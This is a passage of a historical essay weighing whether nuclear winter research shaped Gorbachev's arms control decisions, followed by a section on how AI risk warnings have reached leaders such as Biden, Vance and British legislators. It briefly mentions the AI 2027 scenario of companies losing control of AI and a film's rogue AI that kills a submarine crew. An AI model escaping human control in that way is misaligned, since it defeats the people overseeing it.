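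Leon Goure worked for a defence contractor, and the Defense Nuclear Agency paid for both of his studies. The CIA consulted the intelligence offices of the Defense Department, which planned for nuclear war, and the Energy Department, which built the warheads. It would have suited all of these institutions if nuclear winter were a Soviet talking point. Goure and the CIA were nevertheless right about the quality of the Soviet modelling, and the evidence for this comes from people with no such motive. Richard Turco, the lead author of the TTAPS paper, complained that Soviet scientists had contributed little, and Stenchikov corrected the error himself. The CIA also noted that a few Western scientists disagreed and thought the Soviet work was original.

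Both authors had less evidence about what Soviet leaders believed. The CIA admitted that the leaders' private views "are not known". It expected no change in Soviet forces, partly because the theory was so awkward for Soviet strategy, which relied on massive strikes, if possible before the enemy fired. If the theory was correct, those strikes would be suicidal even if they succeeded. The CIA thought Soviet officials would respond by demanding a standard of proof that scientists probably couldn't meet. It suggested watching for larger emergency food stocks, since civil defence planners who took nuclear winter seriously would have to feed survivors for about a year instead of 30 days.

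Goure saw no such change. In March 1984 the president of the Academy warned that a nuclear war might make the world uninhabitable, then told Soviet scientists to promote the development of defence technology. Civil defence continued as before. Goure took this as a sign that the concern was mostly for show. But the same reasoning would imply that American officials disbelieved their own laboratory, since they accepted that nuclear winter was possible and also kept building missiles.

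### The claim that the KGB invented nuclear winter

Sergei Tretyakov, a Russian intelligence officer who defected to the United States in 2000, claimed much more than the CIA had. In Pete Earley's book *Comrade J* (2008), Tretyakov says that the KGB created the whole theory to stop NATO from deploying its Pershing II missiles. By his account, the agency spread a false report by Soviet scientists among Western peace groups and got the material to *Ambio*, the journal that published Crutzen and Birks.

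The order of events counts against him.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1982 | Crutzen, in West Germany, and Birks, in Colorado, publish their smoke estimates |
| March 1983 | The TTAPS group circulates a long draft |
| April 1983 | Scientists review the draft in Massachusetts; Golitsyn attends |
| May 1983 | Soviet scientists discuss the effects of nuclear war at a conference in Moscow |
| August 1983 | Livermore completes its internal study; Aleksandrov presents his model in Italy |

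Every Soviet study of nuclear winter in this record came after the Western work and borrowed from it. The TTAPS project grew out of American research on Mars in the early 1970s. A forged report also could not explain why a nuclear weapons laboratory got similar results from its own calculations, or why Teller, who would have welcomed the chance to expose a Soviet hoax, could not dismiss the theory.

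The CIA's findings are the strongest evidence against Tretyakov's claim that the Soviets invented nuclear winter. In 1984 the agency was looking for Soviet manipulation, and it had debriefed another defector, a scientist who knew the people and institutions involved. It still concluded that Soviet research on nuclear winter had begun in 1983 and imitated American research. Tretyakov may have heard colleagues boast about a real and well-documented propaganda campaign, since intelligence services like to take credit. His claim of invention is not well documented and is very probably false.

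### How propaganda could persuade at home

Soviet officials treated foreign and domestic audiences differently. Goure found that detailed accounts of nuclear winter went mostly to foreigners, while Soviet newspapers and radio mentioned it only occasionally after the summer of 1984. Officials apparently feared that Soviet citizens would believe the accounts. In July 1984, they instructed civil defence lecturers that Soviet scientists were bringing the truth about nuclear war to the world's public, but that at home this knowledge "must not morally disarm our people".

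The campaign also depended on scientists whom Western scientists would respect. They had to read the research, attend the conferences and answer questions from people like Turco. Some of them probably came to believe much of what they said, and by 1986 even Goure accepted that Soviet scientists had shown serious concern. Nikita Moiseyev, the Computing Center's deputy director, said in 1984 that earlier discussions of nuclear war had rested more or less on emotion but "now they are based on precise figures". The figures weren't precise, but a modeller might sincerely think that numbers would persuade a government used to hearing about the horrors of war.

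The same scientists advised the Soviet government. A general secretary could easily discount a warning from an American astronomer, but less easily one from the Academy's vice president, whatever the Academy's reason for starting the work. A Soviet leader could believe that the warning was both useful abroad and true.

### Velikhov's access to the leadership

If Soviet scientists brought nuclear winter to the attention of their country's leaders, Velikhov was the most likely to have done so. In May 1983 he became chairman of the new Committee of Soviet Scientists for Peace and Against the Nuclear Threat. Four scientists who had worked with him wrote after his death that Reagan's SDI speech had prompted him to found it (von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues, *An appreciation*, 2025). Much of the committee's work was about missile defence, but it soon took up nuclear winter too. In December 1983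 Velikhov and three colleagues spoke about nuclear winter at a forum in the US Senate, at Senator Edward Kennedy's invitation.

The CIA reported Velikhov's claim that he had personally briefed Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko, Defence Minister Dmitry Ustinov and Chief of the General Staff Nikolai Ogarkov on nuclear winter. The claim is plausible because Velikhov had other dealings with Ustinov. He recalled in an interview with the peace researcher Metta Spencer that Ustinov asked him in late 1983 to lead a group assessing SDI (*Interview of Yevgeny Velikhov at Kurchatov Institute, Moscow Oct. 14, 1997*).

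Those briefings can't explain much of what happened later in the decade. Ogarkov lost his post in September 1984, Ustinov died that December, and Gromyko left the foreign ministry in July 1985. Aleksandrov gave a talk on nuclear winter in Córdoba on 31 March 1985, three weeks after Gorbachev took power. He disappeared in Madrid soon afterwards, and nobody has established what happened to him.

Velikhov stayed, and his standing improved. He and Gorbachev had been friends since their student days, according to von Hippel and colleagues, and he went with Gorbachev to London in 1984. But he told Spencer that he had tried to convince the ministries that SDI would never work and "was not strong enough" to overcome their belief that the Americans would build it anyway.

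There is no record of what Velikhov told Gorbachev about the climate. The American physicist Frank von Hippel addressed Gorbachev at two meetings of scientists that Velikhov arranged. He recalls in *Citizen Scientist* (Von Hippel and Kurokawa, 2019) that he spoke in July 1986 about detecting secret nuclear tests, and in February 1987 about deep cuts and the futility of missile defence. Velikhov talked to Spencer at length about space weapons, test bans and ways of detecting warheads, but never mentioned nuclear winter. He was answering her questions more than a decade later, so he may have left it out. But if he had thought the climate models helped change Gorbachev's mind, this would have been an obvious place to say so.

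## Gorbachev's reasons for arms reductions, as stated then and later

Gorbachev made his best-known remark about nuclear winter in New York in September 2000, almost thirteen years after he signed the INF Treaty. He was there to address the United Nations and chair a meeting of the State of the World Forum, which he had founded to discuss problems such as poverty and the environment. He also headed an environmental group, Green Cross International. Salon's *Mikhail Gorbachev explains what's rotten in Russia* (2000) is mostly about the environment and Russian politics, but the interviewers also asked whether the nuclear danger had grown since the 1980s and whether the environment now needed equally daring steps.

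Gorbachev replied that models by Russian and American scientists had shown that a nuclear war would cause a nuclear winter "extremely destructive to all life on Earth". Knowing this, he said, "was a great stimulus to us, to people of honor and morality, to act". He then turned to the environment, beginning with "Similarly".

Gorbachev wanted governments to act on environmental damage, and the comparison with nuclear winter gave him a precedent in which scientists warned and decent leaders listened. His remark may still be true, but he said "us" rather than "me" and named no decision that the models had changed. The stimulus he described could also have been one of many.

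A recollection from 2000 is also weaker evidence than a record from 1986, when Gorbachev had to persuade Politburo colleagues who could object. The records are biased too, since he would have chosen arguments that worked on party officials, and his ally Anatoly Chernyaev took many of the notes. Still, if nuclear winter had moved Gorbachev to act, he would probably have mentioned it sometimes when urging others to act.

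### What he knew when he took office

Gorbachev also mentioned nuclear winter in an August 1994 interview with the Russian scientist Yuri Smirnov, which the historian Zubok quotes in *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning*. Gorbachev said he felt no drama when he received the nuclear "button" as Soviet leader, because he already knew how much destructive power had accumulated. He said a thousandth of it could have destroyed every living thing, and "I knew the report on 'nuclear winter.'"

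It is therefore fairly likely that Gorbachev knew of the research, which is the first premise of the influence argument. He said much the same thing twice, six years apart, and his friend Velikhov was publicising the findings. But in the quoted passage he doesn't identify the report or say who gave it to him. His figure of a thousandth also doesn't match the science, since a thousandth of the world's warheads in 1986 was about 70 and Sagan's lowest threshold was 500. Gorbachev seems to have remembered the research's message but not its numbers.

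Gorbachev also told Smirnov that some of the reformers he had brought into the Politburo came to him "in a state of shock" when they began to receive nuclear documents that they had to sign. They had seemed to know everything already, he recalled, including "the conclusions of the scientists", but signing was "quite a different matter". His account suggests that the research had a limited effect, since they were shocked only when they became personally responsible for the weapons.

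Gorbachev described his distress during a nuclear exercise in which officers simulated an attack on the Soviet Union. As information came in, he had minutes to order retaliation. He said he refused: "I will not press the button even for training purposes." The story may well be true, but it makes Gorbachev look good, and Zubok gives no date for the exercise and cites no other witness. It is also weak evidence about his policy, because he could have been unable to imagine giving the order and still wanted the Americans to believe that he would. In October 1986 he told the Politburo that the country must ensure the "inevitability of our retaliatory strike".

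### The plan of January 1986

On 15 January 1986 Gorbachev took his boldest step in arms control, proposing that the nuclear powers abolish all their nuclear weapons by 2000. Savranskaya and Blanton explain in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* that the plan came from the Soviet General Staff. This origin makes the proposal weaker evidence that nuclear winter influenced Gorbachev than its boldness might suggest.

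Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, its chief, had a few officers working on the plan in secret by the spring of 1985, and they had a draft by midsummer. They held it back until Gorbachev had met Reagan in Geneva in November, then sent a general to show it to him on holiday. The plan had three stages:

1. The superpowers would halve their strategic weapons within five to eight years and remove their medium-range missiles from Europe.
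2. From 1990 Britain, France and China would freeze their arsenals, and all the nuclear powers would scrap their tactical weapons and stop testing.
3. From 1995 they would destroy whatever was left.

According to General Viktor Starodubov, a Soviet arms control expert, the officers had practical motives. They expected the Americans to refuse, which would help Soviet propaganda. If the Americans accepted, the officers reasoned, the Soviet Union would keep its advantage in conventional forces. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2026), a website on Russia's arsenal, notes that even Soviet participants disagree about the plan's origins.

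Soviet planners had also stopped believing they could win a nuclear war long before anyone modelled its effect on the climate. Their doctrine for a war in Europe called for advances of 150 kilometres a day. Studies by a General Staff research group in 1968 and 1972 found that troops on a nuclear battlefield could not advance even 50, and that most of them would die of radiation poisoning. Communist Party doctrine required victory in any war with capitalism, so the planners kept this conclusion to themselves until Gorbachev took power. He would therefore have had a military case against nuclear war even if nobody had discovered nuclear winter.

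Gorbachev took the military's plan more seriously than the officers who wrote it did. He had called for the "complete destruction of nuclear weapons" in his first speech as leader, in March 1985. When Mohr and Schepp asked him whether he had meant it (*If you don't get rid of nuclear weapons, then sooner or later*, 2015), he answered that the discussion about disarmament had already gone on "far too long". He also thought Reagan might accept abolition. According to his spokesman Andrei Grachev, adopting the military's plan let him "trap" the generals into supporting deep cuts.

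Chernyaev wrote in his diary on 18 January that Gorbachev seemed to have decided "to end the arms race at all costs". He gave two reasons: nobody would attack the Soviet Union even if it disarmed completely, and the country could not revive while it carried the burden of the arms race. Chernyaev became Gorbachev's foreign policy assistant only the next month, so this was a well-informed official's interpretation, not a report of what Gorbachev had told him. But the public statement, *USSR Advances Major Peace Plan* (Gorbachev, 1986), also begins with domestic matters, namely the coming party congress and the effort to improve the lives of the Soviet people.

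Many American officials dismissed the plan as propaganda, but Reagan welcomed it, according to the National Security Archive. He wrote in his diary that "we'd be hard put to explain how we could turn it down". Allied governments and the Pentagon resisted, and Reagan's formal reply in February took up only the proposal on intermediate-range missiles. Gorbachev concluded that Washington had never taken the plan seriously.

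### What he told the public

At the party congress in February 1986, Gorbachev argued that countries had become interdependent in the nuclear age. He went further in his book *Perestroika and New Thinking* (1987), placing the interests of all humanity above those of any class and arguing that preparing for nuclear war made no political sense. Zubok, who summarises both arguments, does not mention nuclear winter as part of either.

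Gorbachev's argument for arms reductions hardly depended on nuclear winter, since it required only that a nuclear war would destroy both sides. According to Zubok, the Politburo had agreed since the 1970s that such a war could not be won. Soviet officials went to the 1985 Geneva summit hoping for a joint statement saying so, which was the most they thought they could get from Reagan. When Gorbachev signed it, one of Reagan's advisers nevertheless considered this "a major reversal of Soviet policy."

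On 16 February 1987 Gorbachev spoke in Moscow to an international forum of politicians, scholars, doctors, writers and clergy. Gorbachev (1987) spends several pages on why humanity has to give up nuclear weapons. He says that no one would be left to negotiate after a nuclear war, and that there would be "no Noah's Ark after a nuclear deluge". He mentions the power of a single submarine, the risk of technical error and the spread of weapons to other countries. He does not mention smoke, cold or climate in these pages, although this would have been a good audience for a discussion of nuclear winter.

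Gorbachev said that nobody could imagine the hell that would follow the use of "even the smallest part" of the world's nuclear arsenal. Nuclear winter research may have partly influenced that phrase, since Sagan and his Soviet colleagues had popularized the claim that a small nuclear exchange would be a global disaster. But others had made similar claims before 1983, and Gorbachev did not attribute the idea to scientists.

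In the same speech he said that Soviet foreign policy was "more than ever before determined by our domestic policy". He needed lasting peace so that the country could concentrate on improving itself. He said something similar at the United Nations in December 1988, when the treaty was already in force. In *Mikhail Gorbachev's Address to the 43rd UN General Assembly*, Gorbachev (1988) announced further decisions and again asked foreigners to judge Soviet policy by the "revolutionary restructuring" at home.

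### What he told the Politburo

In private Gorbachev talked mostly about the economy and SDI. The historian Holloway's *The Soviet Preparation for Reykjavik* quotes Chernyaev's notes of a Politburo meeting a few days before the October 1986 summit. Gorbachev warned that if they refused to give way on particular points, they would be drawn into an arms race "beyond our strength" and would lose it, because the race was "already at the limit of our possibilities". He also said that the arms race was "overloading our economy", according to an extract from the meeting of 8 October that National Review reprints from the German magazine *Der Spiegel*.

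The Politburo met again two days after the summit, and the National Security Archive's *Session of the Politburo of the CC CPSU* (1986) contains the working notes. Gorbachev said that an agreement to abolish nuclear weapons would above all have helped the country's social and economic development, adding, "And this is the main thing." Neither nuclear winter nor Chernobyl appears in the notes, although the reactor had exploded less than six months before, so a subject's absence from one set of notes is poor evidence that it had no influence.

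Gorbachev worried less about saving money immediately than about the cost of the next round of the arms race, which could have left too little money for the reforms he was just beginning. At the same meeting he told his colleagues not to touch the defence budget. Zubok dates serious budgetary pressure to the end of 1988, a year after the INF Treaty. The treaty can't have saved much, because the missiles already existed and destroying some of them was expensive.

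SDI threatened to start that next round. In a letter to Reagan, apparently from January 1986, Gorbachev asked why the president made his dream of freeing mankind from nuclear destruction depend on new weapons in space (the National Security Archive has the text). He also feared SDI as a first-strike weapon, and told Reagan so repeatedly at Geneva and Reykjavik. But in March 1986 he wondered aloud in the Politburo whether they should "just stop being afraid of the SDI". He said the Americans were counting on Soviet fear to exhaust the Soviet Union.

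### Chernobyl

A reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986. The government had to mobilise troops, evacuate contaminated areas and explain itself to the world. Zubok writes that the effort reminded many senior officials of the Second World War. Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, later said the disaster "tore the blindfold from our eyes".

Chernobyl was more vivid to Soviet leaders than a television film or a climate model could be, because it was happening in their own country and they were responsible for dealing with it. They could believe that radiation could ruin a region without trusting anyone's assumptions about smoke. Gorbachev still called it "a unique drama and a real tragedy" when the Financial Times asked him about it about twenty years later.

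Leaders can draw different lessons from the same vivid event. Soviet leaders had used memories of the German invasion of 1941 to justify military strength, and they could have responded to Chernobyl in a similar way by demanding better civil defence. Gorbachev instead used it to attack secrecy and the heroic image of Soviet nuclear power. He already wanted to do both, so the disaster may have strengthened his opinions more than it changed them.

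Chernobyl cannot explain the plan of January 1986, which came first, but it more plausibly explains what followed. Zubok says that Gorbachev decided immediately after the accident to seek a breakthrough in strategic arms control. At talks in Stockholm that year, the Soviet Union accepted on-site inspections of conventional forces, its first such concession in any arms control agreement, which later made the INF Treaty easier to verify. In late May, Gorbachev privately told senior diplomats that world war was "the absolute evil". The evidence for Chernobyl's influence is largely the timing and later statements such as Shevardnadze's, which deserve the same caution as Gorbachev's remark of 2000.

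After the Chernobyl accident, Gorbachev made an argument to Richard Nixon that came close to the logic of nuclear winter. He said that if one country kept arming and the other did nothing, the weaker country could still explode all its nuclear weapons on its own territory, which would be suicide for itself and "a slow killing for the adversary". That would require the damage to cross borders, as either smoke or radioactive fallout could. Fallout was the more likely source of the idea so soon after Chernobyl. Zubok treats the argument as new for Gorbachev, who by his own account had known about nuclear winter since at least early 1985.

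### Reykjavik

Frustrated by the slow talks in Geneva, Gorbachev thought of a quick summit while on holiday in August 1986. Akhromeyev and two diplomats drafted instructions that began with nuclear testing and space weapons. Chernyaev told Gorbachev that this would not stun Reagan. He proposed beginning with halving strategic weapons, then removing all medium-range missiles from Europe without counting British and French forces. Gorbachev took most of his advice. Savranskaya and Blanton (2006) report in *The Reykjavik File* that Gorbachev repeatedly told his aides the final goal was to eliminate all nuclear weapons.

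Zubok judges that Reagan and Gorbachev agreed on more disarmament at Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October than all their predecessors combined. Reagan suggested abolishing nuclear weapons within ten years, and Gorbachev agreed on condition that the United States give up testing missile defences in space. Reagan compared SDI to keeping gas masks after a ban on chemical weapons, and repeated the comparison so often that Gorbachev complained.

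In the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting* (1986), Reagan's last offer is that both countries promise to stay in the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences for ten years, while continuing whatever research, development and testing it permitted. Gorbachev refused, and the summit ended without a deal. Savranskaya and Blanton's summaries of the records from that autumn mention SDI repeatedly but never mention nuclear winter.

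Gorbachev came to see Reykjavik as the turning point, and later compared its psychological effect on him to Chernobyl's. This recollection is more trustworthy than the one about nuclear winter because he had said similar things at the time. On the flight home he told his aides that he was "even more of an optimist" than before, and in the forum speech four months later he called the summit "not a breakdown, but a breakthrough". Some of this was salesmanship. He reminded the Politburo that they had planned either to reach an agreement or to use the summit for "unmasking American positions". But he also said privately that the old options were "now buried", and the Soviet Union never returned to them.

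### Separating the missiles from SDI

Gorbachev's insistence on a single package may have prevented a treaty at Reykjavik. Zubok thinks the summit would have succeeded if Gorbachev had proposed a deal on intermediate-range missiles alone. Yegor Ligachev, a senior Politburo member, admitted at the meeting on 14 October that he had considered separating those missiles from the rest but decided against it. Gorbachev told the Politburo that they needed "only the package", but on 28 February 1987 he offered a separate treaty on those missiles.

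One reason was that he had become less afraid of SDI. Soviet scientists, including Velikhov and the space researcher Roald Sagdeyev, doubted it would ever work and had told Gorbachev before Reykjavik that decoys and extra warheads could defeat it cheaply. Soviet designers worked on countermeasures they thought would cost about a tenth as much as the American programme. According to a background paper for the summit, the Soviet Union was four to five years behind in research on space-based defences, but full deployment was not expected until after 2010.

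Scientific advice therefore helped change a decision, but the advice was about missile defence, and it worked slowly and alongside other influences. According to Zubok, Velikhov's commission seems to have given unclear advice, and some weapons designers called SDI a bluff while asking for money to counter it. Gorbachev held out over SDI at Reykjavik despite what his scientists had told him. At the end of October he was willing to allow tests on the ground and in the air, though not in space, but by then Washington was retreating from Reagan's offers.

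Others pressed him to separate the issues. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, whom Gorbachev had just released from internal exile, argued for this at the Moscow forum in February. The journalist Frances FitzGerald credits Sakharov's speech with changing the Soviet position, but Savranskaya and Blanton think Gorbachev's internal documents point to other influences. Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev sent him a long memorandum on 25 February, after a visit by Henry Kissinger and other prominent Americans. The National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019) calls the memorandum the most powerful argument for separating the issues.

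Yakovlev argued mainly from American politics. He said that the right wing of the Republican Party was strong and a presidential election was approaching, so Gorbachev had to sign a smaller treaty soon if he wanted a big one on strategic weapons while Reagan was still in office. The next day the Politburo agreed. In the National Security Archive's *On Soviet-American Relations and Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Armaments* (1987), Gorbachev says that the Geneva talks are coming to a dead end. Andrei Gromyko, the former foreign minister, suggests taking the SS-20s out of the package, though he calls it "a step backwards".

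Over the following months Gorbachev made concessions that his generals hated. In April he agreed to give up the Oka, a new missile that Soviet forces had tested to about 400 kilometres, below the treaty's minimum range of 500. An internal paper later put the range of a modified version at up to 600. He and Shevardnadze kept Akhromeyev out of the meeting where they discussed the missile with Shultz. The defence minister, Sergei Sokolov, called the concession a "state crime". On 28 May a young West German, Mathias Rust, landed a light aircraft beside Red Square, and Gorbachev used the embarrassment to replace Sokolov and purge other senior officers. A more cautious leader, or one more dependent on the army, might well have lost the treaty by refusing to give up the Oka.

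There is much better evidence that the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, influenced Gorbachev than that nuclear winter did. In Moscow in March 1987, she told him that Soviet forces frightened Western Europeans, who remembered Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. There is a record of the conversation, and Gorbachev repeatedly brought up her explanation when the Politburo discussed military doctrine. Yarhi-Milo found that Western leaders gave great weight to their personal meetings with adversaries, and Gorbachev seems to have done the same.

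### Did American strength force the concessions?

Supporters of "peace through strength" argue that the American military build-up left Moscow no choice. Their argument is good as it applies to the missiles in Europe. Soviet leaders feared the Pershing II, which could reach its targets within minutes. Gorbachev called it "a gun pressed to our temple", although American specialists thought the Soviets overestimated its range and accuracy. Moscow had rejected the zero option in 1981, before the Pershings arrived. Once they were in place, Moscow had a reason to trade away a larger number of its own missiles, and Soviet officers who supported the treaty cited this reason.

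Gromyko, who had been foreign minister when the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20, told the Politburo in October 1986 that deploying the missile had been "a major error in our European policy". NATO had responded with missiles of its own, which turned a Soviet advantage into a new danger, and the INF Treaty removed that danger. If NATO had cancelled its missiles in 1983, as many protesters wanted, Gorbachev would have had much less to gain from such a treaty.

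American pressure is a weaker explanation for Soviet policy as a whole. Reagan's military build-up was well under way by 1983, and Soviet leaders reacted by walking out of arms talks and preparing for a long confrontation. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, wrote that Reagan's belligerence "backfired". The pressure on Moscow was much the same under Gorbachev's predecessor, Konstantin Chernenko, who offered no comparable concessions.

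SDI fits the theory worst. Gorbachev feared an expensive arms race in space, which gave him a reason to want an agreement. But the dispute over SDI prevented one at Reykjavik, and he offered the INF deal after he had begun to worry less about SDI. Sakharov's *Of Arms and Reforms* reprints *Pravda*'s report of his remarks at the forum. According to the report, he rejected the idea that SDI would spur Moscow to negotiate and said it was impeding the talks. He complained that *Pravda* had left out his main points, but not that it had reversed his view of SDI.

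Gorbachev and his colleagues denied that they were giving in. Ligachev told the Politburo that they had offered compromises "not as a result of American pressure" but because they wanted disarmament. Gorbachev told the same meeting that the Americans were under an illusion if they hoped to exhaust the Soviet economy. Yet days earlier he had warned that an arms race was beyond the country's strength. He gave that warning before the summit, when he needed to justify concessions, and the denial afterwards, when he needed to reassure colleagues who had seen him return with nothing. The denials are therefore weak evidence of Soviet motives by themselves, even though Ligachev made his in private.

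Meetings with foreigners gave Gorbachev a different reason to make concessions. French president François Mitterrand told him in July 1986 that Reagan had "common sense and intuition" despite the people around him. Nixon told him that Reagan was no longer among those who hoped to make the Soviet system collapse. Savranskaya and Blanton write that by early 1987, Gorbachev's growing trust in the Americans had perhaps done even more than the scientists' doubts to reduce his fear of SDI. A leader who thinks his rival is looking for a chance to attack will find unequal cuts very hard to accept, however poor his country is.

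### Which causes fit the timing

Several possible causes were in place years before the Soviet Union changed its position, as the dates show.

| Possible cause | In place by | Soviet decisions it could help to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Economic decline | about 1980 | A general wish to limit the arms race |
| Nuclear winter findings | late 1983 | General support for abolition |
| American missiles in Europe | late 1983 | Accepting zero on intermediate-range missiles |
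| Gorbachev in power | March 1985 | All the later initiatives |
| Chernobyl | April 1986 | Accepting inspections; urgency before Reykjavik |
| Reykjavik | October 1986 | Expecting that Reagan would agree to deep cuts |
| Less fear of SDI; an approaching American election | early 1987 | Offering a separate INF treaty |

Trachtenberg's *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics* describes a dispute among scholars over when the economy began to affect Soviet policy. William Wohlforth thought that new ideas reached the top leaders in 1982 and 1983. Mark Kramer replied that Politburo transcripts were full of worry about decline as early as 1980. If Kramer is right, Soviet leaders knew about the problem for at least five years before one of them tried radical disarmament. The economy gave Gorbachev a strong motive, but disarmament also depended on having a leader who was willing to act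 on that motive.

Velikhov's briefings on nuclear winter to Gorbachev's predecessors had no noticeable result, and nothing in the known discussions of 1986 and 1987 suggests that the research led directly to cuts under Gorbachev. When he offered a separate treaty in February 1987, the findings had been public for more than three years and the predicted effects were growing milder, so the research can't explain why he made the offer then and not at Reykjavik. Yakovlev's memorandum and the fading fear of SDI can explain the timing.

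For Gorbachev, the first premise of the influence argument is probably true, and the second is plausible but depends on his own account. There is no direct evidence for the third, that nuclear winter altered a decision. The fourth is probably false for the INF Treaty, because the General Staff's plan, the Pershing missiles, Chernobyl and his wish to reform the country would still have given him reasons to reduce arms without the climate models.

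Nuclear winter could still have influenced Gorbachev by shaping his convictions. Zubok thinks that Gorbachev's hatred of nuclear weapons went far beyond ordinary statesmanship. Chernyaev believed that disarmament would never have begun without Gorbachev's determination to prove to everyone that nuclear weapons were an absolute evil. Several things could have produced that determination, including his idealism, his inexperience with the weapons and the scientists he listened to. Nuclear winter may have been among them, but the direct evidence for that is still his statements from 1994 and 2000.

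## How AI risk has reached political leaders so far

Historians can check claims about Reagan against his diary and his staff's memos. The equivalent records for AI are still closed, so most of the evidence comes from published orders, interviews and what unnamed officials told reporters within days of the events. This evidence is often enough to show that a warning reached a leader, the first premise of the influence argument, but it is much weaker evidence of what the leader would have done without the warning.

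### Joe Biden and the Entity

Forty years after Reagan watched *The Day After* at Camp David, President Joe Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* there with his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed. The film's villain is a rogue AI called the Entity, which sinks a submarine and kills its crew in the opening minutes. Fortune (2023) quotes Reed as saying that if Biden hadn't already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about".

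On 30 October 2023 Biden signed an executive order that told AI companies to test new models for safety and share the results with the government before release. Two days later Fortune (2023) wrote that the film had "helped inspire" the order, and the columnist Millard suggested that it might be the only executive order Tom Cruise ever inspired. Reed suggested only that the film added to worries Biden probably already had, which supports the first premise and, weakly, the second.

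Biden would almost certainly have signed the order without seeing the film, because much else was pushing him the same way. His science advisers discussed AI at two meetings and his Cabinet at two more, and he questioned technology executives and civil society groups about it, as Fortune (2023) reports from the same interview with Reed. He had also seen fake images of himself and his dog, and heard software clone a voice. These may well have alarmed him more than the Entity did, since a president is an obvious target for such fakes.

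President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on the first day of his second term, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. Three days later he signed another order that effectively ended the testing requirements, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

### J. D. Vance and AI 2027

In April 2025 a small research group called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario that describes step by step how companies might automate AI research and lose control of the result. The following month the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat interviewed its co-author Daniel Kokotajlo in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025). Days later Douthat interviewed Vice President J. D. Vance in Rome for *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*. Vance reportedly told him he had read *AI 2027*.

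If so, the first premise is true for Vance, but there is little evidence for the others. That year, Trump's advisers pressed Congress to stop states from regulating AI, and Vance acted as a go-between with Trump supporters who opposed the idea. Trump signed an order against state AI rules in December. These details come from a Wall Street Journal article that SarkariForms reprinted as *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos*. They don't prove that *AI 2027* had no effect on Vance, because someone who feared losing control of AI might still prefer federal rules to state ones. But nobody has identified a decision that the scenario changed.

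Vance also responded warmly to Pope Leo XIV's 2026 encyclical, which warned of the dangers of AI. He said that what he had read of it sounded "very profound", according to Inquirer's *Vance hails Pope Leo's AI encyclical as 'profound'*. But a Catholic vice president would be expected to praise an encyclical, and the praise doesn't commit him to do anything.

### The Day After as a model for campaigners

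Some AI campaigners have set out to repeat what they think *The Day After* achieved. Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin founded the Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit. On a podcast published by the center, Raskin said that he and Harris had been saying for a couple of years "that we need a Day After for AI". He wanted people everywhere to feel the same thing at the same time, and so choose a different path.

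They now promote a documentary, *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, which opened in American cinemas in March 2026. Harris, who appears in it, told the writer Sam Harris that it was "really inspired by the history" of the ABC film, in a conversation transcribed by Singju Post. In *The AI Doc*, the filmmaker Daniel Roher asks AI experts whether they want children. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, answers that people should first "get through this critical period", and the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky says he would want them "in some other world than this world". Inskeep (2026) played these answers on American public radio in *Expert talks about the Pentagon's use of artificial intelligence*. The question is a clever way to make an abstract risk vivid, because viewers hear what the experts' beliefs mean for the experts' own lives.

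The campaigners' history is less reliable. Tristan Harris told Sam Harris that the ABC film aired on a Tuesday and that he thought Reagan had watched it in a White House viewing room. It aired on a Sunday, and Reagan saw it at Camp David, but these slips are harmless in a conversation. Tristan Harris also said Reagan wrote of being depressed for several weeks. That claim matters more, because Reagan's diary doesn't say how long he was depressed.

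The Center for Humane Technology podcast also credits the film with giving shape to a mass movement and helping Reagan understand the human stakes of his decisions. But the freeze movement was past its peak when the film aired, and Reagan already wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. The podcast concedes that the film wasn't a "magic bullet", and its more modest claim that a film can nudge events is harder to dispute.

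*The AI Doc* seems designed mainly to reach leaders indirectly, through the public. In *The AI Doc Opens Friday*, the Center for Humane Technology urged people to take friends and colleagues to see the film and then join its "Human Movement". But a call for "a more humane AI future" gives a frightened viewer much less to ask of a politician than the nuclear freeze campaign did, since the campaign could state its demand in one sentence. ABC's audience also included many people with no special interest in nuclear policy, whereas people who buy a ticket to a documentary about AI are probably already interested in the subject.

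There seems to be no public record of a president or prime minister watching *The AI Doc*, so its influence on leaders can't yet be judged. Any effect through voters would take longer to appear and be hard to separate from that of a year of alarming news about AI.

### Briefing British legislators

Since November 2024, the campaign group ControlAI has used a more direct method, seeking meetings with British legislators to tell them that superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people) could cause human extinction. Leticia García Martínez, one of its policy advisers, had briefed more than 70 of them by mid-May 2025, as she describes in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. Just over a third sat in the House of Commons, a similar share in the Lords, and the rest in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. ControlAI now says it has briefed over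 150 parliamentarians and the Prime Minister's office.

*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* reports, using ControlAI's own data, that 125 legislators had signed the group's statement by 5 May 2026. The signatures came from more than 160 meetings, which the group had arranged almost entirely by approaching strangers. Of the signatories, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, so about 7 percent of the Commons had signed.

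That is a high success rate per meeting, but legislators who agree to meet a group that warns of extinction are probably more sympathetic than those who ignore its emails, and some may have already agreed with what they signed.

Signing also requires little commitment, since signatories don't promise to vote for anything. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* says that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security. It asks the government to introduce binding regulation for the most powerful systems, as Labour had promised in its 2024 election manifesto, months before the briefings began.

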